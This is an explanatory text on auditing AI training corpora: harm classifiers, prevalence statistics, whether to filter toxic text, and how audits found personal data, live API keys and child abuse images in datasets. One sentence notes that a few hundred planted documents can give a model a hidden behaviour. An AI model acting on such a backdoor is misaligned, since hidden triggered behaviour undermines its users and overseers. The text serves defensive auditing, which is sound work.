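- sexual content
- illegal activities
- self-inflicted harm, such as suicide and eating disorders

An article on why some people believe the Earth is flat counts as topical for ideological harm. An introduction to ethical hacking counts as topical for illegal activities, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web counts as toxic.

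The researchers first needed pages with reliable labels. They had GPT-4o search a million random Common Crawl pages for anything remotely related to a harm, which left about 50,000. From these they chose pages on a range of topics and added some unrelated ones, for a total of 491. Two in-house experts labelled every page independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

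Next they wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o to assign the three classes, and refined it to do well on the expert set. GPT-4o then labelled three million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Running GPT-4o over a whole corpus would be expensive, so they used 258,000 of the labelled pages to train and test a much smaller model, HarmFormer. It has 149 million parameters and reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page.

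This table shows how well each model identified toxic pages:

| Harm | Toxic pages in expert set | GPT-4o against experts: precision, recall | HarmFormer against GPT-4o: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 73%, 61% | 59%, 44% |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 80%, 57% | 64%, 57% |
| Sexual content | 41 | 89%, 87% | 92%, 88% |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 77%, 77% | 77%, 75% |
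| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 59%, 83% | 88%, 88% |
| Any of the five | – | 87%, 79% | 88%, 81% |

In the bottom row, a toxic page counts as found even if the model assigns it to the wrong harm, so the row can hide confusion between harms. Sexual content is the easiest category to detect, perhaps because its vocabulary is distinctive. For hate and violence, HarmFormer misses more than half of the pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic. The self-harm result for GPT-4o is based on only 12 toxic pages, so finding one more or one fewer would change recall by eight points.

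HarmFormer's scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with the experts. If HarmFormer finds 81% of the pages that GPT-4o correctly labels as toxic, and none that GPT-4o misses, its recall against the experts' labels would be about 64%.

Both models tend to mislabel news reports of hate as toxic. Such a report often quotes the hateful statement and names its target, so it may differ from a page that endorses the statement by only a few words of framing, such as "the court heard that". HarmFormer also learned from GPT-4o labels that contain this mistake. When it repeats the mistake on a test page, its answer counts as correct.

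In the three million pages, GPT-4o labelled 4.1% of Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb as toxic. Sexual content accounted for 2.2% of Common Crawl pages, about half of that corpus's toxic total, but only 0.5% of C4 pages and 0.9% of FineWeb pages. FineWeb's largest toxic category was self-inflicted harm, at 1.6% of pages. Across the three corpora, 91% of the toxic labels in that category were for extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o labelled 10.6% of FineWeb and 6.8% of C4 as topical, compared with 3.4% of Common Crawl, largely because the two filtered corpora have more news and health pages.

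### From flag rate to prevalence

The figures of 2.1% to 4.1% are flag rates, which Mendu and colleagues did not correct for GPT-4o's errors. When most pages are harmless, such errors can make the flag rate very different from the true share of harmful pages.

Suppose that 1% of a corpus is toxic. A detector has a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 2%, meaning that it flags 2% of the harmless documents. In a corpus of 100,000 documents:

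- 1,000 are toxic, and the detector flags 810 of them.
- 99,000 are harmless, and the detector flags 1,980 of them.

The flag rate is 2,790 in 100,000, or 2.79%, almost three times the prevalence. Precision is 810 ÷ 2,790, or 29%. Most of the flags are wrong because harmless documents far outnumber harmful ones.

An auditor who knows the detector's error rates can work backwards. The flag rate is made up of correct and false flags:

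flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

In the example this is (2.79 − 2) ÷ (81 − 2), which comes to 0.01, or 1%.

The simpler formula given earlier, flag rate × precision ÷ recall, works only if the auditor measured precision on the corpus. On a test set that is half toxic, the detector in the example would have a precision of 81 ÷ (81 + 2), or 98%, compared with 29% on the corpus. Using 98% in the formula would give a prevalence of 3.4%, a worse estimate than the uncorrected flag rate. HarmFormer's published precision of 88% has the same problem, because Mendu and colleagues deliberately left most of the safe pages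 out of the data.

The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this problem but is sensitive to the false positive rate. If the auditor in the example assumed a rate of 1.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would be 1.6%. The estimate would fall to 0.4% at a rate of 2.5% and be negative at 3%. Measuring the rate precisely enough requires checking a large random sample of harmless pages, and the result from any sample still has a confidence interval.

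The expert set can't be used to estimate GPT-4o's false positive rate on C4. The set has 167 toxic labels. If each is on a different page, the published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 20 of the other 324 pages, or 6%. But GPT-4o flagged only 2.1% of C4, so its false positive rate there must be far below 6%, and using 6% in the correction would give a negative prevalence. The expert set has many difficult pages, such as news reports about extremists, while most web pages are about subjects like shoes or recipes.

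This table shows what the true toxic share would be under different false positive rates, if GPT-4o's recall of 79% carried over to the three corpora:

| Assumed false positive rate | Common Crawl (4.1% flagged) | C4 (2.1% flagged) | FineWeb (3.9% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The comparison between corpora is uncertain too. FineWeb has about three times as many topical pages as Common Crawl, and these are the pages GPT-4o is most likely to mistake for toxic. GPT-4o's false positive rate is therefore probably higher on FineWeb, so FineWeb may be cleaner than its 3.9% suggests.

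### Whether to remove toxic text

The usual argument for removing toxic text is that models learn to write like their training data. Mendu and colleagues had six base models, which have had no training for conversation or safety, continue the openings of 10,376 passages from web pages. The continuations were toxic 76% of the time when the opening was toxic and 12% of the time when it was not. GPT-4o judged the continuations using the same imperfect prompt. The experiment did not test whether removing toxic text would help, which the researchers leave to future work.

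Other experiments suggest that detoxifying training data does help. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), experiments with GPT2-XL, an older model, produced a version that used far fewer toxic words. Its responses to toxic prompts also became somewhat shorter, and some were empty. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a developer may have to choose between a model that writes toxic text less often and one that is better at recognising it. Later training reduced the effects of filtering but did not eliminate them.

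Developers still filter their pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content before training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using a classifier trained on 10,000 expert-annotated examples to try to remove such content without losing factual text.

The most direct challenge comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

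- **Prompting** means instructing the model to be respectful.
- **Steering** means finding a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity, and pushing the activations away from it as the model writes.
- **Fine-tuning** means training the model further on example responses.
- **DPO** means training it further on pairs of better and worse responses.

These are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minorities and other groups:

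| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic at first but less toxic after every treatment. The researchers' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share space. If its training data contains little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity damages them too. More toxic examples give toxicity a more distinct direction. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations detected toxicity slightly better when the model had been trained on 4chan.

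Strong steering produced the score of 2.6, but it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Weak steering is a better comparison because it did little damage to either model. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again.

Li and colleagues say they have definitively answered whether developers should filter toxic text. That seems too strong for an experiment with one small model and one forum. C4 had also already been filtered with a blocklist, so they tested adding concentrated abuse to a clean corpus, not leaving a web crawl unfiltered. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without the steering and get the more toxic version.

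O'Brien and colleagues speculate about why filtering works better for some purposes than others. Their biology filter removed knowledge that a model can't easily do without. Being abusive requires no precise knowledge, so a model may relearn it from very little text.

Filtering might do less damage to other text if developers removed less of each document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical knowledge. They found that filtering individual tokens removed the unwanted ability with less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents. Developers could still train the filtered models to behave as intended on medical topics, which is some evidence that a model needn't know a subject well to be controlled on it. For toxicity, this approach could remove a slur from a news report and keep the rest. It would probably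 help less with a page that promotes hatred in ordinary words, because no particular token makes the page hateful.

Another option is to label documents and let users decide whether to remove them. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus covering many minority languages, marks pages from sites on a list of 3.5 million adult domains but keeps them, mainly because some of the listed sites are not adult sites.

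## Prevalence: what a sample can say about the whole

GPT-4o's figure of 2.1% for toxic pages in C4 comes from a sample of one million of the corpus's 365 million pages. To estimate the rate for the whole corpus, an auditor has to account for sampling error as well as the detector's mistakes.

### Estimating a rate from a random sample

In a simple random sample, every document has the same chance of selection. If *k* of the *n* sampled documents have a property, the estimated prevalence is *p* = *k* ÷ *n*. Any one sample will usually be slightly off, and the standard error measures by how much:

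standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the usual 95% confidence interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For C4, where *p* is 0.0211 and *n* is one million, the standard error is 0.014 percentage points and the interval runs from 2.08% to 2.14%.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many documents. With 10,000 pages instead of a million, the margin for C4 would be ±0.28 points instead of ±0.03. The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a million pages would give almost the same margin for a corpus a hundred times larger than C4.

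This interval covers only sampling error. GPT-4o's labelling mistakes could matter far more, since correcting for a false positive rate of 1% would roughly halve the estimate for C4. Having GPT-4o label more pages would not fix those mistakes. If experts labelled 1,000 random pages instead, the margin would be ±0.9 points, but GPT-4o's mistakes would no longer affect the result.

Rare content needs much larger samples, because a margin of 0.03 percentage points is too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.001%. For small rates, the margin as a share of the estimate depends only on the number of hits, *k*, and is about 1.96 ÷ √*k*. A hundred hits give a margin of about ±20%, which takes about 5,000 documents at a prevalence of 2% but ten million at one in 100,000. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) used a 0.1% sample of CommonPool to estimate that the full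 dataset has at least 136,000 images of résumés, about one image in 94,000.

### When a sample finds nothing

The formula fails when there are no hits, because it gives an interval of exactly zero. Instead, the auditor can ask how high the rate could be before a clean sample became implausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random documents include no hits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of almost exactly

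*p* = 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death. It works well for samples of more than 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The main training corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used has 409,935,485 documents. Suppose an auditor checks a random million of them for one kind of dangerous text and finds none. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of three in a million on the rate, which still allows about 1,230 such documents in the whole corpus.

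Now suppose that the corpus has 250 bad documents, which is a realistic number to worry about because a few hundred can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. A random sample of a million documents contains one in every 410 documents in the corpus, so the chance that it misses all 250 is (1 − 1/410)²⁵⁰, or 54%.

Both calculations assume a detector that never misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection was whenever a study reports no harm. At the 79% recall GPT-4o had on the expert-labelled pages, the chance of finding at least one of the 250 documents falls to 38%, and the limit of 1,230 rises to about 1,560. A detector that also wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would produce 1,000 flags in a sample of a million harmless documents, and someone would have to read them all to confirm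 that the sample is clean.

This table shows how much of the corpus the auditor would have to check for a 95% chance of including at least one bad document:

| Bad documents in the corpus | Share to check | Documents to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,230 | 0.24% | 1 million |
| 250 | 1.2% | 4.9 million |
| 10 | 26% | 106 million |
| 1 | 95% | 389 million |

*Missing data as data* similarly argues that, in large datasets, finding nothing is much stronger evidence of absence when the sample is nearly the whole population. For a handful of documents, sampling has no real advantage over checking everything.

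### Why web text breaks the assumptions

These formulas treat each sampled document as a separate draw, but web text is clustered because one operator can own thousands of sites. One example is the Slovak page farm. Altemir Marinas and colleagues mention another, the Moscow-based Pravda network, which flooded search engines and web crawlers with 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Clumps do not bias the estimate if the auditor picks individual documents at random from a complete list, but this is slow when the text is stored in large compressed files. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* reports a test in which drawing a random 0.1% sample took 29 minutes, while reading a continuous block of the same size took 77 seconds. Auditors therefore often sample whole files. Luccioni and Viviano, for example, randomly chose 1% of the files in a crawl, each with tens of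 thousands of pages.

If similar pages tend to be in the same file, each additional page from that file adds less information. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of pages taken from each file and *ρ* is the correlation between pages in the same file. Even a tiny correlation matters when files are large. With 10,000 pages per file and a *ρ* of 0.001, the design effect is about 11, so 5.8 million pages would be worth only about 530,000 independent ones.

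Common Crawl divides each crawl into 100 segments, and some researchers use a single segment as a 1% sample. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024) tested how well segments represent the whole by comparing how often the 100 most common file types occurred in each. The match was generally good, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.97 across four crawls.

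However, rarer types could be very unevenly spread. One crawl from 2019 has 37,414 Microsoft Office files that web servers labelled as generic data. An even spread would put about 374 in each segment, but three neighbouring segments have 354, none and 2. An auditor who had only the empty segment, with its roughly 30 million pages, could apply the rule of three and conclude that the crawl has at most 300 of these files, when it has 125 times as many.

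The segment with none of the files also looked like a good sample. Its correlation with the whole crawl was 0.949, slightly higher than the 0.947 for the segment with 354 of them. Thompson suggests using the segments that best match the whole, which is sensible for studying common features but gives little protection against missing a cluster.

### Better ways to sample

Stratified sampling divides the corpus into groups, such as languages or types of site, and samples each separately. The overall estimate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the corpus. Suppose that forums make up 10% of a corpus and that 5% of their pages are abusive, compared with 0.1% of other pages. The overall rate is then 0.59%. A simple random sample of 10,000 pages would estimate it to within 0.15 percentage points. Taking 5,000 pages from each group narrows this to 0.10 points, and a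 simple random sample would need about 23,000 pages to match that.

A stratified sample can be very misleading about prevalence without sampling weights. Mendu and colleagues stratified their expert-labelled pages by topic to include rare harms, so the share of toxic pages among them doesn't estimate the share on the web.

Sampling by domain means drawing web domains first and then a few pages from each. This prevents a few huge sites from dominating the sample and helps estimate how many publishers post a given kind of content. It over-represents pages from small sites, so estimating the share of documents again requires weights. It would also probably miss something like the Slovak page farm, which is hosted on only two domains. Sampling by host would be more likely to find the farm, but would count it as thousands of separate publishers.

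For rare content, the auditor can use a classifier to decide which documents people should read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this approach for posts on an online platform. Each item gets a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to enter the sample. The score is not used as a label. Each sampled item is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. For documents in a corpus, this gives

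prevalence = Σ(*y*ⱼ ÷ *p*ⱼ) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ *p*ⱼ),

where *p*ⱼ is the chance of selecting document *j*, *y*ⱼ is 1 if the reader judges it harmful and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over the sample. Multiplying each term by the document's length gives the share of tokens instead.

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, and a classifier gives 10,000 of them a high score. The auditor reads 1,000 documents with high scores and 1,000 with low scores:

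| | In the corpus | Read | Found harmful | Weight of each | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Low score | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 |

The estimate is 3,990 in a million, or 0.4%. Without weights, it would be 301 in 2,000, or 15%.

The margin of error is roughly ±0.2 percentage points, and simple random sampling would need about twice as many labels to match it. The gain isn't larger because the number of harmful documents among the low-scoring ones remains uncertain. The single harmful document found in that group accounts for a quarter of the estimate. If the auditor had found none there, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of almost 3,000 harmful documents among the 990,000. The method is therefore most useful when the classifier rarely gives harmful documents a low score. Every document must also have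 some chance of selection, so the platform's system assigns a typical score, such as the day's median, to new posts that don't have one.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) agrees that oversampling can give a tighter interval for the same number of labels, but notes that a plain random sample is enough for a single unbiased estimate. It also warns against using an oversampled set to learn how scores are distributed among harmful documents in general, because oversampling changes that distribution.

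An auditor can also use the classifier scores of all the documents. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes a calibration curve, which gives the probability that an item with a given score breaks the rules. The auditor can estimate the curve from a small labelled set and average the probabilities over the whole corpus. This uses more information than counting documents above a threshold, which treats a document just over the threshold the same as one with a very high score. The paper also defines an upper bound that the true prevalence has a 97.5% probability of not exceeding.

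### Samples or a full index

Altemir Marinas and colleagues argue that auditors should index whole corpora. They accept that samples like those of Mendu and colleagues and of Luccioni and Viviano "may be statistically representative", but say that such samples can miss rare toxic clusters and differences between languages. Thompson's empty segment supports their point about clusters. A full index is also very reliable when the auditor knows the exact wording to search for. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched their Swiss German index for random passages of 10 to 300 words from the corpus and found at least 99.5% of them. A 1% sample of documents would have about a 1% chance of including any particular passage, or more if the passage occurred in several documents.

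The main reasons to sample are cost and speed. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora* argues that full scans are too expensive to repeat as often as the web changes. Its method finds recurring phrases and sorts them into categories such as gambling. On a 0.25% sample, the method ran 148 times faster than on the full text and estimated each category's share with a relative error of about 4%. But it recovered only 77% of the phrases, and those it missed were presumably mostly rare.

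These results are compatible because they concern different questions. A sample is enough to estimate what share of a corpus is pornography or how two corpora compare. But an auditor needs to search the whole corpus to find out whether it contains a certain person's address or articles from a known propaganda site.

An index can't measure the prevalence of something as varied as hate speech, however, and when a search has thousands of hits, the auditor can only read a sample of them. Altemir Marinas and colleagues had not finished merging the 95 indexes that held FineWeb-Edu, so they searched a random sample of three.

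Neither method is good at finding a rare cluster whose wording the auditor doesn't know. A classifier sweep over all 410 million documents might flag it, but with a false positive rate of 0.1%, 250 bad documents would be hidden among about 410,000 false alarms. Grouping the flagged pages by site or template might make the cluster stand out.

The published costs cover different tasks and machines, but they give a sense of scale:

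| Method | Text covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch index | 634 GB of German | nearly 8 hours |
| FM-index | 83 TB | 99 days on one machine |
| Word list, then a classifier on flagged documents | 410 million documents plus a smaller final-stage set | 1.5 days on 80 H100 GPUs |
| Analysis of a 0.25% sample | Chinese web text | 1/148 of the time for the full text |

The classifier figures are from O'Brien and colleagues, who put the computation for their filter, including preparing examples and training the classifier, at 0.83% of what it took to train their model. The filter took a larger share of GPU time. It used 2,880 GPU-hours, about 18% of the roughly 15,600 for a training run, probably because filtering used the GPUs less fully.

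The word list also meant that the classifier didn't have to process more than 90% of the documents. If the skipped documents were about as long as the others, running the classifier on the whole corpus would have taken between 3% and 4% of the computation used for training. A developer with enough computing power to train a model therefore usually has enough to run a small classifier over the whole corpus. Expert readers or a large model like GPT-4o are much more expensive per document, so even a developer would normally use them only on a sample.

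## Personal data, credentials and abuse images: when presence alone matters

Some content can do harm or break the law even if a corpus contains only one instance of it. One working password lets a stranger into an account, and possessing one image of child sexual abuse is a crime in many countries. Auditors first check whether such material is present at all, and most of their counts are minimums. With toxic text, one page more or less makes no difference, though whether it makes up 2% or 3% of the corpus may affect how a developer filters it.

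### Personal information and personal data

Hong and colleagues, who audited the image-caption dataset CommonPool, use "personal information" for anything that identifies someone, in practice a name or a face. "Personal data" is a legal term, and its meaning varies between laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes information that anyone can read online. California's privacy law excludes "publicly available" information, such as government records, widely distributed media and details that people have made public themselves. A newspaper photograph of a politician is therefore personal data under the GDPR but probably falls outside the Californian law.

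The laws also apply to different organisations. The GDPR can apply to someone who processes the data of a single European, while California's law covers only businesses above certain thresholds.

Hong and colleagues argue that the Californian exclusion doesn't cover an entire scraped dataset. This is their interpretation of the law, not a court ruling. They reason that a business needs a reasonable basis for believing that a person made the information public, and a crawler collects pages without checking. They accept that parts of a dataset, such as pictures from news sites, may qualify.

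They also draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which people first disclosed it. Someone who posts a résumé wants employers to call the number on it. A company that copies the résumé into a training set breaks that norm, even though the page is public. One CommonPool image shows a high-school student at a queer event, and the caption names the student. The student had supplied the photo for a news interview.

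Software can find a phone number, but the number alone doesn't show whether it belongs to a plumber who advertises it or a patient whose records leaked. Counting the personal information in a corpus therefore doesn't measure how many privacy violations it contains.

### Detecting patterns and names

Some personal details have a fixed format, so an auditor can describe them with a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which characters may follow one another. A simplified pattern for American phone numbers is

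`\(?\d{3}\)?[-. ]*\d{3}[-. ]?\d{4}`

Here `\d{3}` means three digits, a question mark makes the preceding item optional, and the square brackets list the permitted separators. The pattern matches the phone number "(480) 555-0132". It also matches the computer timestamp "1633812509", but it does not match "06 12 34 56 78", a phone number in the French format.

Elazar and colleagues used patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. They discarded some likely errors, such as phone numbers close to the word "ISBN". They then checked up to 100 matches of each type in each corpus by hand and multiplied the total number of matches by the resulting precision. These are some of the results:

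| Corpus | Type | Matches | Precision | Estimated real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4, English part | Email addresses | 219 million | 92% | 201 million |
| mC4, English part | Phone numbers | 6.2 billion | 66% | 4.1 billion |
| mC4, English part | IP addresses | 222 million | 44% | 98 million |
| C4 | Email addresses | 7.7 million | 99% | 7.6 million |
| C4 | Phone numbers | 21 million | 92% | 20 million |
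| The Pile | Email addresses | 46 million | 43% | 20 million |
| The Stack (source code) | Phone numbers | 505 million | 9% | 45 million |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | Phone numbers | 14.7 million | 7% | 1 million |

Matches for the same phone number pattern are correct 92% of the time in C4 but only 7% of the time in image captions. False matches include property reference numbers flagged as phone numbers, citation markers with an @ sign as email addresses, and software versions such as 10.0.0.163 as IP addresses.

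The hand checks used small samples. For mC4, 66 of 100 phone matches were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 4.6 billion phone numbers. For S2ORC, a corpus of academic papers, the sample contained only one phone match. It was correct, so the published precision is 100% and the estimate is 1.5 million phone numbers.

These are counts of occurrences, not of people. Many of the phone numbers belong to businesses or government offices, and the same number can appear on thousands of pages.

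Elazar and colleagues conclude that mC4 has the most personal details even relative to its size, but they appear to have mixed up the token totals of C4, mC4 and OSCAR in their table of rates. With the correct totals, mC4 still has the highest rate of phone numbers, at about 1,500 per million tokens, but OSCAR has a higher rate of email addresses, at 132 per million tokens compared with 74 in mC4.

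They did not estimate recall. Their patterns also can't find details without a fixed format, such as a medical history or someone's name.

Auditors use named-entity recognition to find names. This method uses a model trained on text in which people have marked the names. The model labels each stretch of new text as a person, place, organisation or none of these. It uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise names that were not in its training data and distinguish Washington the president from Washington the city. It does not identify whether a name is private, and it also picks up fictional characters and clothing brands. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used tool, combines this method with regular expressions.

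### The CommonPool audit

CommonPool consists of links to images, with captions and other metadata, and users download the images from the original sites. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random subset of 12.8 million of the 12.8 billion entries. About a fifth of the links no longer worked, which left roughly 10 million images.

The researchers used text recognition to read writing in the images, then ran Presidio on that writing and on the captions. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the writing in 3.3 million images. It also flagged thousands of possible government and financial identifiers, but many of these were random strings of digits. The researchers therefore used the flags only to choose what to inspect, and counted only what they confirmed by eye.

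They confirmed images of credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, Social Security numbers, passports and birth certificates. They do not estimate how many such documents the full dataset contains. One Social Security number was on a military document that a social media account in the person's name had posted. CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

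For résumés they did produce an estimate, in three steps:

| Step | Images |
|---|---|
| Writing in the image mentions a résumé, CV or cover letter | 3,634 |
| Legible résumé or letter, not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matched to a real person online | 168 |

A résumé counted as a match if it shared at least three details, such as a job title, city and graduation year, with a public profile or news article. Since the subset is a thousandth of the dataset, 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in total, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the 637 images dropped in the last step may include résumés of people with private profiles or no profile.

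Of the 168 résumés, 112 included a physical address, and some included a date of birth, a disability or a passport number. A few also listed other people's details, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth. Even if the job seekers chose to publish their own details, these other people may not have agreed to have theirs published.

CommonPool's creators had tried to protect people by blurring faces. By default, their download script blurs every face that the SCRFD detector found. In their own tests, SCRFD found about 91% of faces, so they could expect it to miss some.

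To estimate how many images with faces SCRFD missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face but SCRFD did not. The researchers checked all 1,445 and judged that 854 showed real human faces, 357 showed drawings and 234 showed no face. A rate of 854 in 100,000 corresponds to about 109 million images in the whole dataset, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. This too is a minimum, because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed.

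Most of the unblurred faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Blurring also doesn't protect a person named in the caption.

Some personal information was in the image files' metadata rather than in the pictures or captions. Cameras can record where a photograph was taken, and about 102,000 files in the subset had a location tag. The researchers re-examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the files with coordinates also contained a full name. If those 5,000 are typical, the whole dataset has roughly 29 million images with exact coordinates.

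### Live passwords and keys

Leaked credentials are unusual because software can check whether they are real by trying to log in. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the company Truffle Security did this for the December 2024 Common Crawl archive, which has 2.67 billion pages and takes up 400 terabytes. The company's scanner, TruffleHog, looks for strings that resemble passwords or API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to an online service. It then tries each string on the service and counts it as live only if the service accepts it.

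The scan found 11,908 different live credentials on 2.76 million pages, or about one in every 970 pages scanned. There were far more pages than credentials because 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page. A single key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable neighbourhoods are, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. The most common type was a key for the mailing service Mailchimp, and the scan found nearly 1,500 of them. A criminal could use one to send fraudulent emails in a company's name.

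Testing each credential makes precision very high. Recall is unknown, because the scanner misses formats it doesn't recognise and excludes keys that expired after Common Crawl captured the page but before the test. According to Leon, the archive has far more strings that look like credentials but failed the test or could not be tested.

The evidence doesn't support the title's reference to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, because the scan covered the raw crawl archive, not DeepSeek's training corpus. Many of the keys were in scripts and the code of web forms. Text extraction for a corpus like FineWeb normally removes such code, so a text corpus built from the same crawl probably has far fewer live keys. A corpus that includes raw HTML would keep more of them.

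Truffle Security couldn't realistically explain the problem to about 12,000 website owners, so it contacted the services whose users were most affected, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand keys. Revoking a key makes every copy of it useless, including copies in training corpora, but personal data such as a face or a date of birth can't be revoked.

### Matching images that auditors may not view

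Most institutions in the United States may not legally view suspected images of child sexual abuse, even to verify what they are, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A few child-protection organisations may, and they keep lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the images they have identified. Researchers can compare a dataset with these lists without seeing any of the images.

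There are two main types of hash. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, is computed from the exact contents of a file. Resizing an image or changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so only identical files match.

A perceptual hash depends on what the image looks like. A simple version shrinks the image to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A resized copy gives almost the same 64 digits, so the software counts the digits that differ and reports a match if there are only a few. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for finding known abuse images, uses a more elaborate perceptual hash. Neither type of hash can identify an image that isn't a copy of one on the list.

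### The LAION-5B study

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Parts of this dataset had been used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of technology.

Thiel described the procedure to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. PhotoDNA accepted five queries per second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years. Thiel therefore began with the images rated most likely to be unsafe in the dataset's own metadata. The Stanford team sent only the links, and Microsoft's service fetched and checked the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are permitted to view such material, then reviewed the matches.

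The team searched for entries similar to the confirmed matches, which produced hundreds of thousands of further candidates for PhotoDNA. To look for images not on any list, they used a classifier made by the child-safety organisation Thorn and sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. They also compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION-5B's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material.

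The study found more than 3,000 suspected child abuse images, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). Outside experts validated 1,008 of them. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the images came from many kinds of sites, including mainstream social media, so excluding pornographic sites would not have kept them all out.

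The count of 1,008 is probably too low. The team checked only selected parts of the dataset, and PhotoDNA recognises only known images. About 30% of the links they tried were dead, but some of those images were probably still online when developers downloaded the dataset for training. In many other images, nobody could tell whether the person was an adult. Thiel told Hendrix that dead links alone might add 30% to 50%, and guessed that the true number was two to five times what the study had found.

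### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION (2024), the German non-profit that made the dataset, took it offline on December 19, 2023, a day before the study's official publication. It complains that it learned of the findings from the press, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. But developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

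Cleaning LAION-5B was difficult because a public record of the deleted links would have been a directory of abuse images. In August 2024, LAION released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links to suspected abuse images and tens of millions of other entries that its filters rated as unsafe. Because all of these were removed together, comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which of the missing links are the 2,236. People with old copies can use the new version to delete everything that LAION removed.

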